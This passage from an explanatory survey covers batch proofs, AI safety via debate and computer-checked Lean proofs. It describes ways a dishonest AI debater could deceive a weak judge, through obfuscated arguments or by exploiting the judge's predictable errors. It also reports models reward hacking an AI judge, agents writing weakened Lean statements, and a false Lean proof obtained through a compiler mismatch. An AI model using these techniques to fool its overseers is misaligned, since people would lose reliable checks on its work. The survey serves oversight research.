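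Bronfman and Rothblum's result covers problems whose certificates a shallow circuit can check, including SAT, Clique and 3-coloring. According to Arnon and colleagues, Ben-David (2024) extended it to all of NP and to a wider range of assumptions.

### One proof for many statements

Although computational compression does not cover AND, a prover can still use a batch argument, which is a single short proof that t NP statements are all true. As Goyal (2024) describes it, the proof's length does not grow with t, and no polynomial-time prover can produce an acceptable proof if any statement is false.

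*Rate-1 non-interactive arguments for batch-NP* uses learning with errors to construct a single proof for a batch of statements. If each statement has an n-bit certificate, the proof for the whole batch has n bits plus an overhead that depends only on the desired level of security. A million certificates of 10,000 bits each total 10 billion bits, but the batch proof has only 10,000 bits plus the overhead.

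This length makes sense because in many batch arguments the proof needs room for only one certificate. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) uses a common type called somewhere extractable. Whoever creates the reference string can secretly select one statement and later extract its certificate from any accepted proof. The prover cannot tell which statement was selected. If statement 417 is false, it has no certificate, so no proof can pass when the string selects 417. A prover whose false proofs passed with other strings would therefore have a way to distinguish the strings, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. The same reasoning applies to every statement, so the prover has to be honest about all of them.

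The verifier must still know what the statements are. If they are a million unrelated formulas, it must read all of them. The verifier can read much less if a short program generates the statements, which is the case that *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* considers. For example, the single sentence "every even number from 4 to 2 million is the sum of two primes" describes one statement for each number, with the two primes as its certificate.

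The same idea makes long computations checkable. The prover hashes the computer's memory after every step and uses a batch argument to prove that each step follows from the one before. A single program describes all these statements, so the verifier needs only the program, its input and output, and a short proof. *Rate-1 non-interactive arguments for batch-NP* notes that batch arguments have led to short arguments for all deterministic polynomial-time computations.

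Recent work has made batch arguments more efficient. *Batch Arguments with Optimal Communication* (Döttling, Malavolta and Paneth, 2026) reduces the overhead enough that a prover can apply batch arguments to other batch arguments any polynomial number of times and still have a short proof. It also relies on learning with errors. *Pairing-Based BARG for NP with Constant-Size Proofs and Applications* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) achieves constant-size proofs that take a constant amount of computation to verify, but under a new assumption that researchers have had little time to test. Batch arguments are not yet routine tools, and Balbás, Fiore and Nguyen (2026) describe their result in *Splitting Bilinear Groups* as a step toward practical efficiency.

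Batching against a prover with unlimited computing power is possible for a narrower range of problems, such as those where every true statement has exactly one certificate. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) gives a protocol for proof systems in which a prover who departs from the prescribed messages almost always fails. The protocol roughly halves the number of claims in each round, so a million claims shrink to one or two in about 20 rounds, which the verifier then checks directly.

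The table compares these methods. None of them requires trust in the prover, but some require trust in whoever creates the reference string.

| Method | What the checker reads | Who the checker trusts | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | the whole instance and n bits | nobody | none |
| PCP | the whole instance and a few bits of a proof of length polynomial in m | nobody | none |
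| Interactive PCP | the whole instance, one bit of a string of length polynomial in n, and a conversation of length polynomial in log m | nobody | none |
| Interactive proof for quantified formulas | the whole formula and a conversation of length polynomial in n | nobody | none |
| Hashed PCP | the whole instance and a conversation of length polynomial in log m | nobody | collision-resistant hash functions exist |
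| Computational compression | the whole instance once, then a short formula and its certificate | the creator of the reference string | learning with errors is hard, even for some sub-exponential algorithms |
| Batch argument | all t statements, or a program that generates them, and a proof about as long as one certificate | the creator of the reference string | learning with errors is hard, in the main constructions |

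## Can a person or a model judge a large task by inspecting a small part of it?

A reviewer who has to approve a large program, a legal contract or a long proof can rarely read all of it. The limits on compression are relevant to this problem, but researchers proved them while studying preprocessing, so applying them to review means restating the reviewer's question in the terms of the theorems.

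### Review tasks as OR and AND

Suppose a program has a million modules and a reviewer wants to know whether any of them fails on some input. If the inputs are short and the modules run quickly, this is an NP question for each module, because a failing input is a certificate that can be checked by running the module. The question about the whole program is therefore an OR of a million NP questions. Other reviews are ANDs. For example, if a project has a million subtasks and a feasible plan for a subtask is easy to recognize, then asking whether every subtask has one is an AND of a million NP questions.

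Unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly, no fast summarizer can always reduce either question to a single question whose length doesn't depend on the number of parts. This holds no matter how skilled the expert reading the summary is.

This reading of the theorems is an interpretation, and it has conditions. The theorems concern summarizers that must work on every program, and the programs people write may be much easier to summarize. The individual parts must also be hard, because if each module accepted only a hundred inputs, the summarizer could try them all and report the answer. The limit also applies to one fixed summary, which the summarizer writes in polynomial time without help from anyone who knows the answer.

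Someone who has found a failing input can report it briefly. Naming one of a million modules takes 20 bits, and the reviewer needs only those bits and the input to confirm the failure. In the project example, a critic can name a subtask that they think has no feasible plan, and the planner must then produce one. Either way, the reviewer inspects one part in a million. But if nobody reports a failure, the reviewer can't conclude that the program works unless someone capable was trying to find a failure.

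### Debate and cross-examination

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge with much less time or skill decides which is right. The competition gives each model an incentive to look for mistakes in the other's argument.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced debate query complexity, a measure of how much the judge of a debate has to read. Both debaters know the whole input and take turns writing bits. The judge may read bits of the input and of the debate, choosing each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits the judge can read that still lets the honest debater win on every input, whatever the opponent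 does. The debate may be very long, since only the bits the judge reads count.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit computes the answer through a series of gates, each combining two earlier values. Alice claims the answer is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from the two inputs, or if he named the final gate and she gave it the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

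If the answer is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the answer is 1, Alice must still write 0 for the final gate, or she loses at once. Correct values throughout would give 1, so at least one gate must be wrong, and Bob can name it.

For example, suppose the question is whether the string 1011 contains an odd number of ones. One gate checks whether the first two bits differ and outputs 1, because they do. A second gate does the same for the last two bits and outputs 0. The final gate checks whether those two outputs differ and outputs 1. Alice claims the answer is 0. If she gives the true values 1 and 0 for the earlier gates, her final 0 doesn't follow from them. If she changes the second gate's value to 1, the final 0 follows, but the second gate's value no longer matches its inputs.

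Naming a gate in a circuit takes about log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and checking it takes three more. The judge therefore reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, rounded up. In the example, that is five bits, one more than the whole input. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates (about a billion), it is 33 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds only one more.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads q bits can reach fewer than 2^q positions over all possible disputes. If the answer can depend on each of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so q must be at least log₂ n. To decide whether a million-bit string has an odd number of ones, a judge therefore needs to read at least 20 bits, and with cross-examination 23 are enough. A judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

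For shallow circuits, the debaters can instead trace a path from the final gate back to the input. Suppose the final gate is an "and". If Alice says its value is 0, she has to name an input to it that is 0. If that input comes from an "or" gate, Bob has to name one of that gate's inputs that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge reads. This takes one bit per layer of the circuit, plus one more.

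Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that a judge reading O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, those solvable with polynomial memory and polynomial-length advice. This class contains NP and coNP, as well as games with polynomially many moves.

One direction of the proof uses cross-examination twice. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had shown that a polynomial-time judge who reads a whole debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Alice now also writes out that judge's calculation, gate by gate, and Bob points to a gate he claims is wrong. The new judge checks only that gate. In the other direction, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many positions, so a polynomial-length table can describe what the judge does. The debaters can skip every round the judge never reads, which leaves an ordinary debate of polynomial length with the table as advice.

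According to the paper's conclusion, an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. The theorem is weaker, because O(log n) hides a constant factor. If the original judge's calculation needs n³ gates, the bound for a million-bit input is 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

### Why the compression limits still hold

The judge can answer a question about a huge input after reading only 33 bits because Bob selects which bits to read. This doesn't contradict the theorems that rule out compression. Bob finds the error by evaluating the circuit and comparing it with what Alice wrote, then names a gate for the judge to check. For hard problems, no one knows a polynomial-time method that could do Bob's part. A summarizer would have to choose what to keep without knowing where the error is, and across all possible disputes it could be at any of the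 billion gates.

In Dell and van Melkebeek's model of conversations, the powerful party knows only what the fast party sends it, whereas in a debate both powerful parties see the entire input.

The 33 bits are not a certificate either, because if Bob names a correct gate, the judge rules for Alice even if her transcript contains an error elsewhere. The bits are informative only because Bob wanted to win and would have named an error if there were one. A debate can therefore settle whether a formula is unsatisfiable without providing the short proofs of unsatisfiability that the standard assumption rules out.

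A judge without Bob could check random places but could easily miss sparse errors. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much a reviewer learns when a document passes a spot check, and simulated the process with claims from fact-checking datasets. The reviewer checks five claims without error and rejects the document if any of them is false. A document with two false claims passes 22 percent of the time if it has 10 claims and 88 percent of the time if it has 80. If half of all documents are reliable, passing the check raises the probability that a document is reliable to 82 percent for the short documents but only 53 percent for the long ones.

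Human error makes repeated spot checks less reliable. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider an organizer who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random. If one of 100 requirements is violated, each check has a 1 percent chance of finding it, and the organizer needs 299 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. If the organizer also wrongly reports a violation in 1 percent of checks, a flawless schedule has only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 299. Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) make random checks effective by spreading every error over much of the proof, but nobody knows how to rewrite a contract or a schedule that depends on human judgment in this form.

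### Can the honest debater find the error?

The results on debate query complexity assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the honest side has to do far more work than the liar, the guarantee has little practical value. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023; published at ICML 2024) addresses this problem. It covers tasks that someone could in principle carry out step by step, where some steps require a human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of times the judge has to consult a person does not grow with T.

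The protocol is again cross-examination. Alice writes out all T steps and predicts what a person would say wherever the task calls for a judgment. Bob names a step, and the judge checks it, asking a person if necessary. Bob can find an error by redoing the task and comparing the results.

People don't always agree, so another version lets Alice predict probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning. Alice may leave out a study after predicting that three-quarters of experts would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks experts and compares the result with Alice's figure. The number of experts the judge needs grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final outcome. It does not grow separately with T.

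The constant is enormous, however. With the figures in the paper's protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem shows that the work of judging need not grow with the size of the task, but nobody could run this version as written.

Both versions also need a transcript in which a person can assess every step. Such a transcript may be too long to write. For example, a model might answer in a few steps using patterns it learned from its entire training data, while a transcript that people could follow might need as many steps as there are documents in that data.

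The obvious remedy is to explain only the disputed step. Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. A full explanation would take about a million steps. If Bob disputes one of the original steps and Alice explains only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in total.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

This remedy fails when Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't tell where. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into, say, a million intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. Bob can use a fast test to establish that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding an interval that contains one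 is hard for both of them. At most two of the million claims are false, so if Bob guesses, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting every argument that Bob says contains an error, because Bob could also say that about a correct argument.

One proposed fix lets Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. He multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, about the factors of the product. If the copy claims that an interval contains no factors when Bob knows it contains one, he can prove it wrong. If it admits that it can't tell, this casts doubt on Alice's original claims. The fix requires Bob to create problems with known answers that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, creating a solved example is as hard as solving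 one, so the fix doesn't work in general. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another protocol, prover-estimator debate, to reduce the risk from such arguments.

### Steps that the judge gets wrong

Debate limits the number of judgments a person makes, so errors don't accumulate as they do over 299 spot checks. But the debaters choose which step the judge sees. If a person would misjudge one step in a thousand, a debate with a million steps contains about a thousand that a dishonest debater could exploit. Alice could hide her error in a step that people wrongly accept, or Bob could attack a correct step that people wrongly reject. The judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the debaters can predict the judge's mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open how to extend their results to judges who are wrong about some questions.

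Early evidence also suggests that people find isolated steps hard to assess. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

### Doing without the second debater

Debate also requires that the two sides be about equally capable and that one of them argue for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) says these assumptions may be unrealistic and asks when a single prover is enough. Standard interactive proofs don't apply directly because they need a precise mathematical description of every step, and no one has such a description of human judgment.

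Their main result concerns robust tasks, whose outcome stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. Suppose the outcome can withstand errors in 1 percent of them. The prover writes down every judgment it relied on and commits to the list with a hash tree, like the one in Kilian's arguments. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the outcome follows from the list. The judge picks entries at random and asks a person those questions. If more than 1 percent of the entries are wrong, 300 random checks miss them all less than 5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the outcome is correct despite any errors. The number of checks depends on the permitted error rate but not on the length of the list.

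This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give one that is secure against any prover but needs more communication and more judgments.

Some condition like robustness is unavoidable with a single prover. If changing any one judgment changes the outcome, the judge has to check them all, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every task of this kind. This weakens the case for using single-prover checks on legal contracts, an example in both papers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras chose contracts because a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract whose validity depends on one comma is not robust, so random checks would probably miss the error, while an opposing debater could point to it. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking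 several people the same question. This protects against mistakes in judging the comma, but only if someone asks about it.

In the other setting, the answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, and the judge needs only one of them. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the judge needs a trustworthy source that has already processed the whole database.

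### What happens when judges see only part of the material

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as their theory predicts. The existing experiments are much less precise than the protocols, because judges read ordinary prose and debaters can argue however they like.

In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. One copy defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both had a page-long description of each world. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another copy of the model a limited number of times whether the description supported a particular statement. The debaters argued each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The table gives the share that the dishonest debater won.

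| Questions the judge could ask | Judge as large as the debaters | Much smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

A few questions made the judges worse. About 60 percent of the larger judge's new mistakes followed a misleading answer. In one case, the honest debater said that a penalty had been paid without dispute. The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the model answered "no" instead of "not addressed". The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusted that debater. In cross-examination, by contrast, the disputed step decides the case, and the check on it is exact. Some of the harm in the experiment came from the unreliable answers, and the increases in the smaller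 judge's mistakes could partly be due to chance.

A model can find nearly as many errors from a small part of the source as from all of it, if that part is well chosen. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked language models to find errors in AI-written text and varied how much of the source material the models saw. Models shown only the 11 percent of the source most relevant to the claims still found 98 percent of the errors they found with the full source. The worst of three models reached a balanced accuracy of 78 percent with the source, while the best reached only 59 percent without it, where 50 percent is chance. Using the most expensive model, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, didn't make up for the missing source.

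In one of their examples, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. But one of the passages gave a price range, which the judge noticed as soon as it saw the passages.

Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make answers worse. In a test of following instructions, a model's answers initially met 84 percent of the requirements. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70 percent. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, they met 87 percent.

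### Experiments with human judges

In earlier experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as mixed. Short debates didn't help in the first trials. In later trials, judges did better with two debaters than with a consultant, a single adviser who argued for one answer.

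Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts by language models. The judges had to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half began with a general belief that favored the false statement. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued against each other, with three short turns per side. Among people judging alone, debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. Accuracy after debate was still low, since guessing would give 50 percent. The two groups also started at different levels of accuracy, which makes the comparison less direct.

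Weaker language models didn't benefit consistently. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Results also depend on the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1 percent of the time, and language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks in debates about detective stories shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

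### Pointing to an error in practice

Cross-examination relies on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematical proofs. One language model searches a proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another model decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On research-level problems, a model ranked a random invalid proof as more doubtful than a random valid one 68 percent of the time when it judged whole proofs, and 90 percent of the time when it judged specific suspected errors.

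The aim was to save experts' time without discarding many valid proofs. When the system could reject at most 5 percent of the valid ones, experts had to review 46 percent fewer invalid proofs than with a method that polls a model repeatedly. When no wrong rejections were allowed, one version of the system couldn't reject any of the invalid solutions to a set of competition problems, although further training fixed this. The checking model still saw the complete proof, so the experiment is evidence that pointing to an error helps, but not that the checker can ignore the rest of the proof.

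Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when such criticism helps a weaker judge. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. The judge saw the problem and the solution in full. In three of five pairings of models, the judge gave better verdicts with a critic than when it heard only from the solver. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

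In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after a critic gave its opinion, and they summarized that opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate these two causes from each other or from the models' general ability.

Training might give debaters a stronger incentive to point out real errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with a standard method that trains a model on another model's verdicts. Under the standard method, the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Under debate, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there through many training steps. But it leveled off below the level reached by training on the correct answers, and it is still unknown whether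 the benefit extends to tasks without checkable answers.

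## What must a person still read when a computer checks the proof?

If an author writes a mathematical proof in Lean, the language OpenAI and Anthropic used for their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a computer can check every step, which gives reviewers an alternative to spot checks and debates. A person then has to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, and the list of axioms behind the proof. People now accept proofs with millions of lines after reading very few of those lines.

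### What the machine checks

In Lean, every object has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement. This kernel is unrelated to the kernels of parameterized complexity. It checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it, or how they found it.

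Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of what a person still has to read. In words, its formal statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if a, b and c are positive and n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. A reader should check that the conditions are right. The statement would be false without "positive", because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, or if n could be 2, because 3² + 4² = 5². It uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and order, which Lean's community library, Mathlib, already defines.

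The proof also needs elliptic curves and modular forms, but the statement doesn't mention them. If the author defines a modular form incorrectly, the proof may fail, but the meaning of the theorem stays the same. A reader who cares only about the theorem can therefore skip those definitions.

The proof is a certificate that a computer checks in full, so people only have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. This doesn't compress the proof, and building Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. Kernelization computes a short instance from a long one. Here the short text is the statement, which existed before the proof, and people can't tell from it whether the theorem is true. The limits on compression therefore don't apply, but the method doesn't help when nobody has a proof.

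### The large proofs of 2026

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

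Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. The agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the first, or about 11 million lines shorter. But a person checking what the new proof proves still has to read the same theorem.

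The company Axiom Math formalized a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematics.

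The formalization exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof. The most serious was a flaw in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the Lean proof had to use a different argument.

The classification of finite simple groups (CFSG) is the theorem that every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a member of one of 16 families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Its statement depends on many more definitions than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, although Scientific American wrote in 2015 that the theorem itself is quite simple and that "It is the proof that gets gigantic." In 2019, van Doorn wrote the statement in a few lines of Lean in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*. A reader also has to check the separate definitions of each kind of group that those lines relied on.

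A library has no single final theorem, and anyone may use any of its definitions in a new statement, so all of them matter to somebody. In November 2026 Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Each Lean declaration has a tag linking it to the corresponding passage in the original text, making the two easier to compare.

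| Formalization | Lines of Lean | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August | 13 million | one line about natural numbers |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeat | about 1.9 million | the same theorem |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | a short statement and the definitions of all the groups it lists |
| Stacks Project | about 16 million | every definition and theorem the reader wants to use |

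### Auditing the Fermat proof

The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checked each theorem separately and assumed the theorems it relied on. The platform could therefore mark two theorems "proved" even if each relied on the other. The small team at Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, or if any proof contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents proved.

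The team then used two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that depends only on Mathlib, and reran the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The second, nanoda, is an independent kernel written in another programming language, and it accepted every declaration.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalize the same theorem by hand, also audited the code. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled it and ran the standard checking tool. He then asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since such a line might interfere with Lean itself. The agent flagged about 100 lines, or one in 130,000. Buzzard inspected them and found that they defined a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. Because he relied on the agent to find the suspicious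 lines, he could have missed one that let a false proof through, but that proof would still have had to pass Comparator and nanoda.

### Statements that don't mean what people think

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. Some of Lean's conventions are also surprising. In the natural numbers, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and dividing any number by 0 also gives 0. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) gives an example of a statement that is too weak. Proving that a particular route visits every stop exactly once is much easier than proving that a method finds such a route whenever one exists. If the formal statement includes only the easier claim, Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

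Testa (2026) notes in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written definitions and statements tend to go wrong in this way more often than human-written ones. The agents in the Fermat project usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma that treated two maps as equal because they became equal after multiplication by a number r. This is true of maps that respect the group operation, but the lemma didn't require that. On a 12-hour clock, for example, moving the hand forward six hours changes the time, but doubling the old time and the new one gives the same result. Another agent objected, and the first agent found its error about an hour and a half before the proof was complete.

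A false lemma mostly wastes time, because nobody can prove it. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If a typo in the classification replaced one sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. But if the definition of "Lie type" accidentally included every group, the theorem would be trivial, and the proof checker would accept a proof of a few lines. The same could happen if the definition of "simple" were too narrow.

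One way to guard against a wrong definition is to prove known facts about it. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructed 15 of the sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proved that each group is simple and how many elements it has. A definition of the wrong group would usually fail these tests. But two of the families contain different groups of the same size, so Höhn distinguished them by counting their types of involutions, which are elements that cancel out when applied twice. Proving such facts takes much more work than writing the definitions. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define but much harder to prove anything about.

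Another protection is to have someone else write the statement. An AI-driven project proved in Lean that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built from cyclic groups of prime order. According to the project's description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a community benchmark had already stated the theorem in Mathlib's standard vocabulary. Comparator checked the proof against the benchmark's version, so the AI agents could not have weakened the statement unnoticed. Most new theorems have no such independent version, which is why Mathlib's automatic tests don't check statements, according to Yury Kudryashov in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025).

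Comparator also accepts challenges in which the solver must supply part of the statement. For an open conjecture, the solver might fill in an "answer" and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to it. The solver could fill in the conjecture itself, which would make the proof trivial, so a person has to read whatever the solver filled in.

Theorem names can also mislead readers. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and others, but they cover only the cases used in that proof. Its documentation advises against citing them as formalizations of the general theorems. The final theorem is unaffected, but someone who reused one of these results because of its name might assume far more than the agents proved.

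A person must still check the text that accompanies a formal proof. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, found an error in the text of an OpenAI paper on coloring the numbers from 1 to W. The main result has a Lean proof, but the paper misquotes an earlier bound, giving the exponent as k instead of k − 1. Gasarch assumed that the proof was correct but wondered what other errors the paper contained.

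### Extra axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. One of the three standard axioms makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third guarantees that related elements become equal when new objects are built by treating them as the same.

Authors can add their own axioms, but Lean cannot check whether these are consistent, according to its reference manual. Van Doorn's 2019 project openly used an axiom that proves any statement, including false ones such as 1 = 2, so that he could write down theorems and definitions without proving anything.

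An author could hide such an axiom anywhere in millions of lines, but the command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those in other files. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes an automatic test that compares this list with the expected one for each of a project's 56 declarations, so any new axiom triggers an error.

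Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list matters. The security company found that Lean sometimes produced two different results when extracting a one-character piece of text at an extremely large position. The function's logical definition gives an empty result, but its faster compiled version returned the entire text. The researchers used both results to prove that an empty text equals a nonempty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines, which Lean marked as a correct proof.

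Lean's kernel had not made a mistake. The proof used native_decide, which lets compiled code settle a calculation and adds an axiom asserting that the result is right. "#print axioms" therefore listed four axioms instead of three. Someone who saw only the check mark would have accepted the false proof without learning from this list that it depended on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report.

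### Faults in the kernel

A fault in Lean's kernel is harder to notice because it could let a false proof through without any extra axiom. The Next Web reports that people had recently found such faults, and Buzzard considered whether Claude's agents might have exploited one. He judged this extremely unlikely because the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs. He also reports that OpenAI's models reviewed Lean's own code and found no such fault in the version used.

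An independent kernel such as nanoda offers better protection, because a false proof would have to get past both programs. Testa also lists lean4lean and leanchecker among the tools that recheck finished proofs. These tools also help against attempts to bypass the kernel or tamper with compiled files. Two kernels can still share a weakness if the logical rules they both follow are faulty.

### Tasks without a formal statement

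Formal proof also works outside mathematics when people can state precisely what they want. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems that people have verified with tools like Lean. People can have much more to read in these cases. For example, stating that a compiler is correct requires defining what programs mean in both the source language and the machine language, and someone has to check those definitions.

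Many reviews have no formal statement to prove. One can prove that a program never divides by zero, but to prove that it does what its users need, someone must first write those needs down. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair contract clause, a serious flaw in a study, or a summary that leaves out nothing important. If a lawyer defined "fair" as meeting twelve precise conditions, a machine could check a clause against them, but people would still have to decide whether the conditions captured fairness, which is what they disagreed about originally. Debate and other methods that rely on human judgment are meant for tasks like these.

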